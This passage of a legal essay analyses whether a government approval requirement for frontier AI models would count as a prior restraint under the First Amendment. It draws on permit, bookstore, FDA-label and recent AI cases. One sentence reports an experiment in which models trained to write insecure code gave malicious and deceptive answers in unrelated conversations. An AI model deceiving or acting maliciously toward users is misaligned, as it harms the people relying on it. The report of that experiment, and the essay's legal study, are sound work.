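Many officials have loosely defined powers. Under *Lakewood*'s nexus test, people can challenge such powers in advance only if the law granting them is tied so closely to speech, or to "conduct commonly associated with expression", that it creates a serious risk of censorship.

Brennan gave the example of a mayor with complete discretion over which vendors may put soda machines on public property. The mayor might refuse a permit out of spite to a vendor who is also a political activist. But the refusal would stop the vendor from selling soda there without directly restricting the vendor's speech. The vendor could sue over an actual abuse, but could not challenge the law on its face.

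Brennan treated laws of general application, such as building codes, in the same way. A city could conceivably use a building permit to punish an unpopular newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but he considered such laws "too blunt a censorship instrument" to justify a lawsuit before someone alleges actual misuse. Most applicants for building permits are not publishers, so a court can compare the newspaper's treatment with that of everyone else. The exception therefore postpones the constitutional challenge without permitting officials to discriminate.

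Lakewood's limit on facial challenges has been hard to maintain. The Ninth Circuit allows a facial challenge if a law by its terms regulates speech or plainly expressive conduct, or if it significantly restricts opportunities for expression. In *Epona v. County of Ventura* (2017), the court found unbridled discretion in a permit system for hosting weddings on private property. Five years later, in *Spirit of Aloha*, it considered Maui's zoning rules, which covered all kinds of land use but put heavier requirements on religious institutions. The court held that these heavier requirements created a sufficient nexus to expression. Clifton agreed only reluctantly that the temple could bring its facial challenge, and complained that the court had stretched the nexus test too far.

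### Is a frontier-model rule more like a building code?

It is unclear whether a law that requires approval only for frontier models is a general safety law that occasionally affects speech, or a rule aimed at an activity commonly associated with expression. If it is a general safety law, a developer must wait for a refusal and then show that officials misused their power. If it is aimed at an expressive activity, a developer can challenge the officials' discretion as soon as the developer is subject to the law.

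The government would emphasize that a threshold based on computing power applies to a model whatever opinions it expresses, and whether its users write essays, design proteins or run a warehouse. Officials would be looking for dangerous capabilities, much as a building inspector looks for bad wiring. On this view, a developer who wants to publish a model to make a point is like the newspaper that needs a permit to build a new printing plant.

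The developer would reply that a building code covers houses, factories and shops, while this rule covers a few companies whose products all generate language, so a court could not compare them with a large group of unrelated applicants. The same companies would return with each new model, as the Plain Dealer had to return each year. A refusal would also have a more direct effect than in the soda example, because it would prevent the public from using that model to produce or receive any text. And the testers would see how the model answers political questions, even if the law required them to ignore the answers.

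A rule does not fall under *Lakewood* just because it is narrow. A permit law for nuclear reactors also covers only a few companies, and nobody thinks it licenses speech. The developer's argument works only if releasing a model is itself expressive or commonly associated with expression, which courts have not settled. Release could also fall in between, as an activity that is not expressive itself but makes speech possible. *Speech-Facilitating Conduct* (Campbell, 2016) examines such activities, including recording video and contributing to a campaign. The Supreme Court has protected some activities of this kind.

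The law's scope would also matter. Congress could put frontier models under a broader law on dangerous technologies that imposes the same duties on laboratory equipment and industrial control software. That would look more like a building code, although *Spirit of Aloha* suggests that heavier duties for the models alone could undo this advantage if the First Amendment protects their release. A rule that applied only to models that converse with the public would look more like a permit for newspaper racks.

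## When do courts judge a permit requirement more leniently?

A permit rule can omit some of the procedures *Freedman* requires if officials may not refuse a permit because of what the applicant will say. Courts have also been more lenient when a law punishes conduct that expresses nothing, and when an agency reviews health claims on product labels. A government defending an approval requirement for AI models would probably make all three arguments, but some fit AI better than others.

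### A permit for a marijuana rally

The Windy City Hemp Development Board applied several times for permits to hold rallies for marijuana legalization in Chicago's parks. The Park District granted some and denied others. The group sued, arguing that the permit ordinance was invalid on its face because it lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the group in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002).

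The ordinance required a permit for any event with more than 50 people and for amplified sound. The Park District had 14 days to decide and could take 14 more by notifying the applicant in writing. A rejected applicant had seven days to appeal to the general superintendent, who had seven days to rule. As many as 42 days could pass before the applicant could sue in state court, not much less than the 50 to 57 days the Court had found too long for Chicago's film censors. The Park District never had to go to court itself, and the ordinance set no deadline for the judge.

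The Park District could refuse a permit only on 13 listed grounds, including that the application was incomplete or false, that the applicant had not paid the fee or had damaged a park before without paying for it, or that someone else had already booked the space. It had to give its reasons in writing and, where feasible, suggest how to fix the application.

Justice Scalia's opinion distinguished this system from Maryland's film censorship. No ground for refusal "has anything to do with what a speaker might say". Large picnics and soccer games needed a permit too, so the ordinance was not directed at communication. Its purpose was to share limited space, protect the parks, prevent dangerous uses and make people pay for damage. The Park District therefore did not have to sue every time it refused a permit, and the ordinance did not have to set a deadline for courts to rule.

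The ordinance still needed adequate standards and effective judicial review. The Court found its 13 grounds for denying a permit "reasonably specific and objective". One ground, an "unreasonable danger to the health or safety" of park users, employees or the public, somewhat resembles the list that failed in Birmingham, but it concerned the physical risks of an event in a park and came with a dozen narrower grounds. An AI law could copy the phrase, but a judge would find it much harder to decide whether a model is unreasonably dangerous than whether a crowd is.

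The marijuana group also objected that the Park District "may", but need not, refuse a permit on these grounds, so it could overlook a missing form for groups it favored. The Court answered that judges should deal with favoritism "if and when a pattern of unlawful favoritism appears". The Court was more trusting here than in *Lakewood*, where the mayor's power alone was enough to invalidate the ordinance. The cases differ because Chicago's officials could waive a listed defect but could not invent a new reason to refuse. An AI office could probably have the same flexibility to excuse a late filing.

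Mark and Scher therefore overstate *Thomas* when they treat procedural safeguards as unnecessary for content-neutral permits. The safeguards they list include clear standards and judicial review, and the Court required both.

Applying *Thomas* to AI raises two further problems. First, the Court was discussing permits for a public forum, which is government property open to speech. A city has to stop two groups from booking the same lawn, but one company's release does not take up space that another company needs, so safety would have to justify the whole permit requirement. Second, the Court noted that the Dallas ordinance in *FW/PBS* had targeted businesses that sold sexually explicit speech. If releasing a language model is expressive, a law that covers only the developers of such models looks more like the Dallas ordinance than like Chicago's. The government might then not have to go to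 court but still have to provide O'Connor's two safeguards, a short fixed period for its decision and prompt judicial review.

### Closing a bookstore

In the fall of 1982, an undercover deputy sheriff investigated Village Books and News Store, an adult bookstore in Kenmore, New York. The deputy saw customers engage in sexual acts in view of the proprietor, and men offered the deputy sex for money at least four times. The district attorney sued to close the store under a public health law that required any building used for prostitution or lewdness to close for a year.

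New York's highest court applied *O'Brien*, the test for laws that restrict speech only incidentally, and ruled for the store, reasoning that a court could order the sexual activity to stop without stopping the sale of books. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 6-3 in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that *O'Brien* "has no relevance to a statute directed at imposing sanctions on nonexpressive activity". O'Brien had burned his draft card to make a point, but the sexual activity in the store had no element of protected expression, so the state did not have to show that a milder remedy would fail.

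Burger reasoned that every penalty takes away some opportunity to speak. A person who pays damages has less money for political advertisements, and a thief in prison cannot make speeches in the park. O'Connor, concurring, gave the example of a newscaster arrested for a traffic violation. If these effects triggered First Amendment review, courts would have to apply it to nearly every law.

The Court recognized two situations in which review is still necessary. The first is when conduct with a significant expressive element prompts the penalty, as in *O'Brien*. The second is when a law regulates something non-expressive but inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. In 1983, for example, the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on large purchases of paper and ink that fell almost entirely on newspapers. Burger and O'Connor also warned that the result could be different if officials used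 the nuisance law as a pretext for suppressing books.

This would be the best route for a government because it avoids First Amendment review of the law altogether. It suits a rule on how developers protect their computers from thieves, or a penalty for a company whose AI agent breaks into a hospital's network. An approval requirement is harder to defend this way. Burger gave two reasons why closing the bookstore was not a prior restraint: the owners could sell the same books elsewhere, and no official had decided in advance that anyone should not distribute particular materials. An office that refuses to approve a model blocks its release nationwide, based on a decision about that particular model.

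These differences matter only if the First Amendment protects the release of a model. If a court found that release expresses nothing, the government could rely on *Arcara*, and the developer would have to argue that the law, like the tax on ink, singles out a business whose products generate speech.

Justice Blackmun, dissenting with Brennan and Marshall, thought a court should look at what a law does to speech, whatever conduct triggers it. He wrote that under the majority's apparent theory, a bookstore whose books encouraged customers to commit the illegal acts would have more protection than one whose books had no effect on anyone. Blackmun meant this to expose a paradox, but the first store resembles a model whose instructions help a novice make a weapon. The government cannot easily say that the danger from such a model has nothing to do with expression, though New York could say that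 about prostitution in a bookstore.

### 540 days to approve a label

Comparing AI models to drugs suggests another defense of pre-release testing mandates. Federal law keeps a new drug off the market until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and few people would call that speech licensing. But a case about the FDA's power over the wording of labels is more useful here than one about its power over the drugs themselves.

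Under a 1990 nutrition labeling law, the FDA required dietary supplement makers to get permission before putting certain health claims on a label, such as a claim that a nutrient reduces the risk of a disease. The agency allowed a claim only if there was "significant scientific agreement" that the evidence supported it. A company that used an unauthorized claim risked criminal prosecution. In *Nutritional Health Alliance v. Shalala* (1998), a trade and consumer group and a retailer challenged these rules in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

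At first the FDA had no final deadline for deciding. After the trial judge found this unconstitutional, the agency gave itself 100 days to deny a petition or accept it for review, 90 more to deny it or propose a rule allowing the claim, and 270 more to issue a final rule. The total was 460 days, or 640 with extensions. While the case was on appeal, Congress set a limit of 540 days, and the appeals court treated that limit as the length of the restraint.

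The Second Circuit rejected as too broad the government's argument that the doctrine of prior restraint does not apply to commercial speech, and it agreed with the trial judge that a system without a deadline would fail. But it upheld the 540 days under *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court's intermediate test for commercial speech. The last part of that test requires that a restriction be no more extensive than necessary. The court found that this one met the requirement because the labels were purely commercial speech about health, consumers needed protection before any harm occurred, and the FDA needed time to evaluate the evidence and build a record that a court could use. It also found the standard of "significant scientific agreement" definite enough to limit the agency's discretion.

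The FDA alone could take 540 days, more than seven times the 74 days that the Supreme Court allowed customs officials and the trial court combined in *Thirty-Seven Photographs*. The judges also did not require the FDA to go to court to defend a refusal. If the FDA missed the 540-day limit, the statute required only that it explain the delay to Congress, and the court declined to decide whether that was constitutional. A 60-day review of AI models seems short by comparison.

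The decision supports an approval gate less strongly than these numbers suggest. The FDA restricted only what companies printed on supplement labels. A company could sell its vitamins while it waited for approval, and the FDA did not control claims about them in books, magazines or ordinary advertisements. Under an approval gate, a developer could not release its product until it was approved.

The speech also differs, because a health claim on a bottle encourages someone to buy the bottle, while a model's answer to a question about the French Revolution does not advertise anything. This is true even if the user pays for the answer, just as a newspaper article does not become commercial speech because the newspaper costs money. *Nutritional Health Alliance* would therefore better support government review of a developer's advertising, such as a claim that a model is safe for children, than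 review of the model itself.

The challengers never named a health claim they wanted to make, so the court could not tell whether the FDA's standard would block truthful claims and refused to decide that question. It did decide whether the wait was too long, since every applicant would have to wait. An AI developer could probably also challenge the length of a mandatory review before submitting a model. But if it argued that the tests were too strict, a court might refuse to decide until it had a model that had failed them.

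### Why *O'Brien* and *Lakewood* can both apply

The Second Circuit considered both the length of the wait and the FDA's discretion, which are separate problems. Courts applying *O'Brien* or another form of intermediate scrutiny decide whether a law restricts more speech than its purpose can justify. *Lakewood* concerns whether a law lets an official choose among speakers for reasons that a court cannot check. A content-neutral permit rule must satisfy both requirements, according to FindLaw's *Government Speech and Government Property Under the First Amendment*. *Thomas* dealt mainly with procedure and discretion because the marijuana group had not argued that the permit rule burdened speech too much.

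A law can pass either test and fail the other. Imagine a city that bans all marches downtown except between midnight and 4 a.m. The rule is clear and leaves officials no discretion, but hardly anyone will see a march at that hour, and the city would struggle to justify the restriction. A second city allows marches at any time with the mayor's permission, which she always gives within an hour. The delay is trivial, but the law is invalid because she can refuse for any reason, even though she never has.

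An AI law could have either defect. Congress might prohibit the release of any model that correctly answers more than half the questions on a standard biology exam. An official could apply that rule mechanically, but it would keep many harmless models from the public. Or Congress might give an office five days to stop any model it considers "unsafe". That would delay developers very little but leave them dependent on the office's goodwill.

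### Is a dangerous-capability test content-neutral?

Under *Thomas*, a permit system is exempt from *Freedman*'s requirements only if it is content-neutral, and *O'Brien* applies only if the government's interest is unrelated to suppressing expression. The government would therefore want to show that its tests measure what a model can do rather than what it says.

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein defended SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, in a 2024 Lawfare essay. They argue that a law like SB 1047 regulates model weights because of the dangerous capabilities the weights enable, not because of anything they express. In their example, safety experts try to make a model design a new biological weapon. If they succeed, the developer has to add adequate controls or shelve the model. They compare this requirement to a ban on outdoor fires during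 a dry year, which is constitutional even though protesters cannot burn effigies until the ban ends.

The comparison works well for some tests. Suppose testers see whether a model can break into a server on a computer network built for the test. They can score the result by checking whether the model got in, without reading what it wrote along the way, because the danger comes from what the computer does.

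*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) supports this part of the argument. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but treated the law as content-neutral, because its justification, keeping China from collecting data on some 170 million American users, was unrelated to the videos' content. The government could likewise defend a testing mandate as a way to stop break-ins, whatever text a model produces while committing them.

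A biology test is a harder case. Testers might ask for help culturing a pathogen, read the answer, and fail the model if the instructions would work. A developer would say that this plainly judges content, because the model fails for the information in its answer and would pass if it answered incorrectly or refused to answer.

A rule can be content-neutral even if someone has to read the speech to apply it. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the city had stricter rules for billboards that advertised something located elsewhere than for signs about the premises where they stood. An inspector had to read a sign to know which rules applied, but the Supreme Court held that the distinction was content-neutral on its face because the inspector read the sign only to learn where the advertised thing was, whatever its subject. The subject does matter in a biology test, because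 the testers read the model's answer to find out whether it contains a particular kind of knowledge.

Good intentions would not make a testing mandate content-neutral either. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), which *Contemporary Speech Doctrine and the Principle of Content Discrimination* reprints in part, a lower court had found an Arizona town's sign code content-neutral because the town did not disagree with anyone's message. The Supreme Court reversed because the code had different rules for political, ideological and directional signs, which made it content-based whatever the town's motive. A statute that requires an office to test AI models for knowledge of biological weapons also singles out a subject.

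The closest precedent is probably *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law prohibited giving terrorist groups "material support", including training and expert advice, and a human rights organization wanted to teach two such groups to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government defended the law as a regulation of conduct, but the Supreme Court held that it regulated this speech by content, because the organization could talk to the groups about some things but could not teach them a specific skill. A biology test measures something very similar to teaching a specific skill. Mark and Scher cite the case mainly because the government won anyway, on national security grounds. The government can therefore lose the argument about neutrality and still defend the law, but it must meet a more demanding standard than *O'Brien*'s.

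The government could also argue that the Constitution does not protect workable instructions for a weapon, so screening models for them burdens protected speech only incidentally. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) gives this argument some support. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if at least a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. Although the rule depended on content, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*.

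Relying on *Paxton* alone to justify an approval gate would be risky. Minors have no right to see the material in that case, but no court has held that all useful information about pathogens is unprotected, and much of it is in textbooks. Adults in Texas can also enter the site by proving their age, whereas if an office refuses to approve a model, nobody can use it for anything, including the millions of people who would never ask about pathogens. The decision may also have limited reach. Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* calls the result surprising because the Court had applied strict scrutiny to similar questions in earlier internet cases.

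A broader objection would cover even the hacking test. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that a language model is itself pure speech because developers choose the training text with care and the result reflects their choices. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. On this view, any law that directly restricts the creation or release of such models warrants strict scrutiny, no matter what the testers measure. This would be a large step for a court. A cookbook is also speech, but a rule against selling books printed with poisonous ink would not regulate its recipes. The objection is stronger against tests that fail a model because of its answers.

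Mark and Scher add that a test on one subject can affect what a model says about others. Developers train a model until it passes, and they do not fully understand the side effects of that training. In one experiment, models that researchers had trained to write insecure code sometimes gave malicious and deceptive answers in unrelated conversations. Safety training can also worsen a model's political biases. A court would probably treat such effects as incidental if officials did not intend them, but it would still count them against the government when weighing the burden on speech.

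### Weapons and politics

Suppose the office also tested models for political bias by asking each one about abortion, immigration and the president, and refused to approve those whose answers were too slanted. To grade the answers, an official would have to decide what a balanced view of abortion is. A developer whose model failed could get it approved by changing the opinions the model expresses. This is viewpoint discrimination, which courts treat as the worst kind of content discrimination, so all of *Freedman*'s safeguards would apply again. Even with good procedures, the test would probably be unconstitutional, because the government has no legitimate interest in making private companies' models politically balanced.

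China's system resembles this. Paradis describes audits in which officials review a model's training data and answers, under rules that prohibit undermining national unity and require AI systems to follow "socialist core values". Companies prepare by removing problematic material from the training data and keeping lists of sensitive keywords.

A conservative model and a liberal one both fail a weapons test if they give the same working instructions for a pathogen. A court might still decide that the test is content-based because it singles out a subject, but the test does not favor one side of a debate. Writers who disagree about AI and the First Amendment are fairly close on two examples. The Lawfare essay accepts that courts would rightly strike down a law against AI systems criticizing the government. Paradis, who wants strict scrutiny for laws aimed at models, accepts that precedent would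 support a ban on AI systems generating instructions for making illegal drugs or arranging a murder.

A test of how well a model can persuade people is a harder, intermediate case. It might be useful, since a very persuasive model could help someone run a fraud or manipulate an election, and testers could score persuasiveness whatever opinions the model promotes. But the harm would come entirely from the effect of the model's words on listeners, and much political speech is meant to persuade. A court would have good reason to be more suspicious of this test than of a test of pathogen-related capabilities, even though both measure what a model can do.

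Congress can reduce the risk by saying in the statute that a model's opinions are never grounds for refusing a permit. If the statute instead let the office refuse models with "harmful outputs", the office could start by refusing models over outputs about pathogens and later refuse them over political outputs, without new authority from Congress.

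## Is releasing an AI model speech, or conduct closely tied to speech?

Most of the arguments so far depend on whether the First Amendment protects releasing a model at all. When Mark and Scher surveyed the cases in September 2025, the Supreme Court had never decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech. Lower courts have only begun to consider AI.

People who argue about whether releasing an AI model is speech are often talking about different things. Some mean the weights, which a developer can publish as a file. Others mean the text that the model outputs to users, or the developer's choices about training data and which requests the model should refuse.

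The answer may differ for a model's weights, its outputs, and the developer's choices about how it responds. A right to publish weights would help only developers of open models, because a company that hosts a model on its own servers never publishes the weights. Protection for outputs would help developers of both open and hosted models. Protection for a developer's choices would matter most if an office refused to approve a model until the developer changed how the model responds.

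### Can a file of numbers be speech?

In early 2024, after reports that the Commerce Department might restrict exports of some AI systems, civil-society organizations and academics warned that export controls on model weights could violate the First Amendment. They relied on cases that protected source code, the text that programmers write. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that those cases do not cover weights.

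Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read. Weights mainly determine how a computer turns an input into an output, and a typical model has billions of them. Rozenshtein prints the source code for a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot tell what the numbers mean without running the model or analyzing it with sophisticated tools.

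A researcher can still learn a lot from a model's weights, but Rozenshtein responds with an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor. Letting someone take apart a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not turn the padlock into speech. If it did, robbing a bank would be speech too, because it shows people how to rob a bank. Rozenshtein also considers a comparison with raw scientific data, such as seismograph readings, which are just as hard to read as weights and may have some protection. He answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, even if the weights also record information about the world.

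The Lawfare essay that Rozenshtein wrote with Salib and Bloomfield adds the Supreme Court's usual test for expressive conduct. The person must intend to convey a particular message, and the audience must be likely to understand it. Uploading a file of weights usually cannot meet both conditions, though burning a draft card on the courthouse steps plausibly can.

Paradis responds that almost all electronic speech is unreadable in its raw form. A CD holds music as tiny etched marks, and a digital photograph is a list of numbers until software decodes it. Developers train language models on text that the First Amendment mostly protects, so Paradis asks at what point encoding that text removes the protection. Speech also does not need a clear meaning to be protected. The Supreme Court protects a song's music as strictly as its lyrics.

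The CD comparison has a weakness, which Paradis partly concedes. A CD reproduces what the musician recorded, whereas a model does not store a faithful copy of its training text and can generate arguments for opposite conclusions depending on what a user asks. Paradis sees nothing in existing precedent that makes this difference decisive. That may be right, but no precedent prevents a court from treating it as decisive.

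Even writers who divide an AI system into parts disagree about which part is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. Paradis gives the weights the strongest protection, as an encoded body of speech, but would let the government regulate most algorithms under *O'Brien* because they are instructions for doing something. Under Mark and Scher's view, a developer could publish its training code and a paper describing its methods while a government office was still deciding whether to allow release of the weights.

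Rozenshtein accepts two exceptions. A developer might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, in which case the government would win if it met the conditions in *O'Brien*. Restricting weights might also violate the rights of people who want to use the model. The government could not ban a video game, for example, merely because nobody can read the compiled code on the disc. Rozenshtein thinks this second exception has little practical effect because most people use models that companies host and do not need the weights. That reasoning is fair for export controls on weights, but it does not work for an approval gate that also covers hosted models, because the public cannot use a new model in any form until the office approves it.

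The question was still open in the fall of 2026. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings have left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. That uncertainty is a good reason to follow Vagle's advice and build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. Without them, the government could lose the whole regime if courts decide that weights are speech, which would be much worse than having followed some procedures it turned out not to need.

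### Whose opinion is it that Paul is the best Beatle?

In a 2024 law review article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Peter Salib argued against protecting outputs. The Lawfare essay summarizes the argument. Developers build general models to produce almost any statement, including ones that neither the developer nor the user knows or believes. ChatGPT might answer that Paul is the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, and it is hard to say which person expressed that opinion. A video game with a story is different because its writers decided what the characters would say.

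The essay still accepts that models deserve some protection as tools people use to express themselves, and that listeners have rights. But it expects courts to apply a lenient test in such cases, often intermediate scrutiny, and concludes that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have survived that test. On its reasoning, preventing mass casualties is plainly a substantial interest, the bill was limited to extremely hazardous capabilities, and the state did not have to choose the least restrictive means.

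The three authors also describe versions of the bill that might fail even this test. In these versions, California would reject every developer's safety certification without reading it, or deliberately set a standard that no model could meet. They consider these extreme cases. SB 1047 itself let developers either certify that they had reasonably excluded the dangerous capabilities or take precautions against misuse. The authors' confidence in that bill does not necessarily apply to an office that can refuse any model it finds "unsafe".

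In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues from the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a federal law let the post office hold back a Chinese communist magazine until the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. The Supreme Court found even that small step unconstitutional because it limited the addressee's right to receive the magazine. Barthold argues that if Americans have a right to read foreign propaganda, they also have a right to read what a language model writes.

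Two of Barthold's other cases bear more directly on licensing. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), police arrested a union leader for addressing oil refinery workers without the license Texas required for recruiting union members. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement and noted that it also infringed the workers' right to hear the speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), Los Angeles convicted a bookseller of possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that if booksellers were responsible for the contents of everything they stocked, they would stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. Barthold concludes that the government cannot get around readers' rights by restricting the companies that supply the text.

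All of this speech had human authors. Barthold acknowledges that the Court has sometimes described the right to listen as completing someone else's right to speak, but notes that it has also treated access to information as valuable in itself. Mark and Scher are not persuaded that having a listener is enough to make something speech, and write that the crash of a tree falling in the forest does not become a form of speech because someone hears it.

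Mark and Scher find the missing human intention in the user. A person who asks a model to draft a letter to the editor is using it to speak, just as a painter uses a brush, although the painter has much more control over the result. The user cannot predict every sentence, but they doubt that a court would withhold protection for that reason. This is probably the hardest argument for a government to dismiss, because it does not depend on a machine having opinions. It fits a letter or a speech well, but fits less well when someone tells an AI agent to find flaws in a company's network and leaves it to work overnight.

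### The developer as an editor

The First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of articles, even if outsiders wrote them all. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether it similarly protects social media companies' choices about their feeds. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting the companies' power to remove posts or make them less visible. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly analyzed the facial challenges. But to guide those courts, a majority explained that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts.

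Barthold notes that an AI developer chooses the training data, sets the goals of training, and decides what the model should refuse to do. When Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, people blamed Google, which then changed the generator. Barthold takes this as evidence that the public already sees outputs as the result of a company's editorial decisions. Some developers record these decisions in documents that set out a model's values. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that regulating the contents of those documents would raise First Amendment problems.

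The comparison with a social media feed is imperfect because a social media company ranks or removes posts that already exist. An AI developer sets general policies for text that does not exist yet and that nobody at the company will read before the user does. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related question but did not answer it. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a company leaves it to a language model to decide which posts are hateful and should come down.

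Barthold replies that a speaker does not have to control every detail. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where the paint would land. The organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade let almost anyone march and did not edit the marchers' messages, yet the Supreme Court held in 1995 that the parade was the organizers' own expression. Barthold considers it enough that a human made some choice along the way and that the final product is expressive.

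Designing a dishwasher also involves choices, so the test must rely mostly on its second half, whether the final product is expressive. Barthold and Salib disagree on that question. *Moody* therefore helps a developer much more if a court already thinks of a model's answers as speech.

Some courts have read *Moody* narrowly. Barthold complains that several have treated Barrett's question as if she had answered it. Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block a California law that restricts personalized social media feeds (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Google, TikTok and Meta had failed to show that the law infringed their First Amendment rights, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*.

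The editorial argument would be strong against an office that refused to approve a model because officials disliked the values its developer had given it. The argument is weaker against a test for dangerous capabilities, which leaves most choices about values to the developer. Barthold, however, counts a developer's decision to keep a model from giving hacking instructions as an editorial choice. On that view, a law requiring every developer to do the same would override the judgment of any that disagreed. A court might accept this and still find the reason for the law strong enough to uphold it.

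### What have courts said in AI cases?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and its founders over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to her lawsuit, which Legal Newsline describes, he died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots that imitated *Game of Thrones* characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the public has a right to receive the chatbots' speech. It compared the suit to earlier ones that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game *Dungeons and Dragons*.

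On May 21, 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando wrote that the court was not prepared to hold that the output of a large language model (LLM) is speech. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." Barthold, who thinks the ruling defies both law and logic, says Conway relied on Barrett's question about human choice.

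Courthouse News reported that Conway said the company's models are not speech, but the words it quotes do not go that far. Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, before either side had presented evidence, and found that the company had not made its case. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had urged roughly this approach, arguing that outputs lack human intent and that a court should not resolve the First Amendment issues without a factual record.

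The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, asked for early review of the tentative *Garcia* ruling by a higher court, warning that the first decisions about a new technology can become the default for decades. The case later settled. The ruling expresses one trial judge's doubt, which other judges are free to adopt or ignore.

It was also a suit for damages over something that had already happened. A judge who doubts that a chatbot's answers are speech may still worry about officials deciding in advance which chatbots the public can use. But if courts turned Conway's doubt into a rule, the government could more easily argue that releasing a model expresses nothing, and that *Arcara*, the bookstore case, removes First Amendment review.

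The other leading case challenges California's AB 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether any of it is copyrighted, and whether it contains personal information. The AI company xAI sued, arguing that the law compels it to speak. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his opinion at length.

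Bernal thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, because the law gives people information they can use to choose between competing models. He therefore applied *Central Hudson*, the intermediate-scrutiny test that the Second Circuit used for supplement labels. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not the likelihood it needed to block the law at that stage.

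xAI also argued that California was trying to influence its models' opinions indirectly by exposing the data behind them. Bernal answered that nothing in the statute showed a plan to regulate or censor models based on their training data. A court could not give that answer so easily about an approval gate, because an office that can refuse a model does have power over what reaches the public.

On November 18, 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's ruling, and the court had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports California and argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that transparency laws can help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. LawAI notes that the appeal may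 clarify when a state can make developers publish information about their models. The judges can decide that question without ruling on whether a model, or its release, is speech.

### Nobody reads a newspaper rack

A developer may be able to challenge a pre-release approval requirement without proving that a model's weights are speech. Under *Lakewood*'s nexus test, a challenge can proceed if the law is closely tied to expression or to conduct commonly associated with expression. The Plain Dealer could therefore challenge the mayor's power over newspaper racks, even though a rack conveys no message of its own.

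Rozenshtein's best point, that nobody can read weights, matters much less under the Lakewood test, because a developer can compare the weights to the newsrack and what people read and write with the model to the newspaper. A developer that hosts its model can make the same argument about its app.

The Lawfare essay opposes broad protection, but it supplies part of this argument by describing general AI systems as tools for composing, transmitting or refining human expression, among other uses. Mark and Scher also cite *Lakewood* when they classify limits on open release and API access as administrative prior restraints, though they expect courts to leave the weights themselves unprotected.

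The test does not completely avoid the dispute over outputs. If a court followed *Garcia* and refused to treat a model's answers as speech, the developer would have to rely on what users write and publish with the model's help. That is still a great deal of expression, but it is one step further removed from the release.

The government might argue, as Rozenshtein observes, that people have other models to use. Justice White made a similar argument in *Lakewood*, but it did not persuade the majority. The availability of other models matters under *O'Brien*, but it does not stop an official from using a vague standard to punish a company for its model's politics.

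A developer who succeeded with this argument would win only the right to challenge the office's discretion before any refusal. The court could tell Congress to write definite standards and leave for another case whether weights are speech and whether every refusal must survive strict scrutiny. That approach might appeal to a judge who does not want to rule on whether a machine can speak.

### A tool with many other uses

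The main argument against applying the nexus test is that people use frontier models for much more than expression. The Lawfare essay mentions designing proteins and predicting biological interactions. Companies also use models to repair software and manage supplies. Every newspaper needs electricity, but nobody thinks that a permit for a power plant is open to challenge under *Lakewood*. The test's phrase "commonly associated with expression" must therefore require more than being useful to people who speak.

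Producing language is not enough to distinguish a language model from a power plant, though a developer could argue that it is. As Mark and Scher observe, a person may read a model's text, or software may convert it into an action such as a web search. A model that runs a warehouse might produce thousands of lines of text a day, all of them instructions to other software. If text alone were enough to meet the test, the test would cover almost everything a model does.

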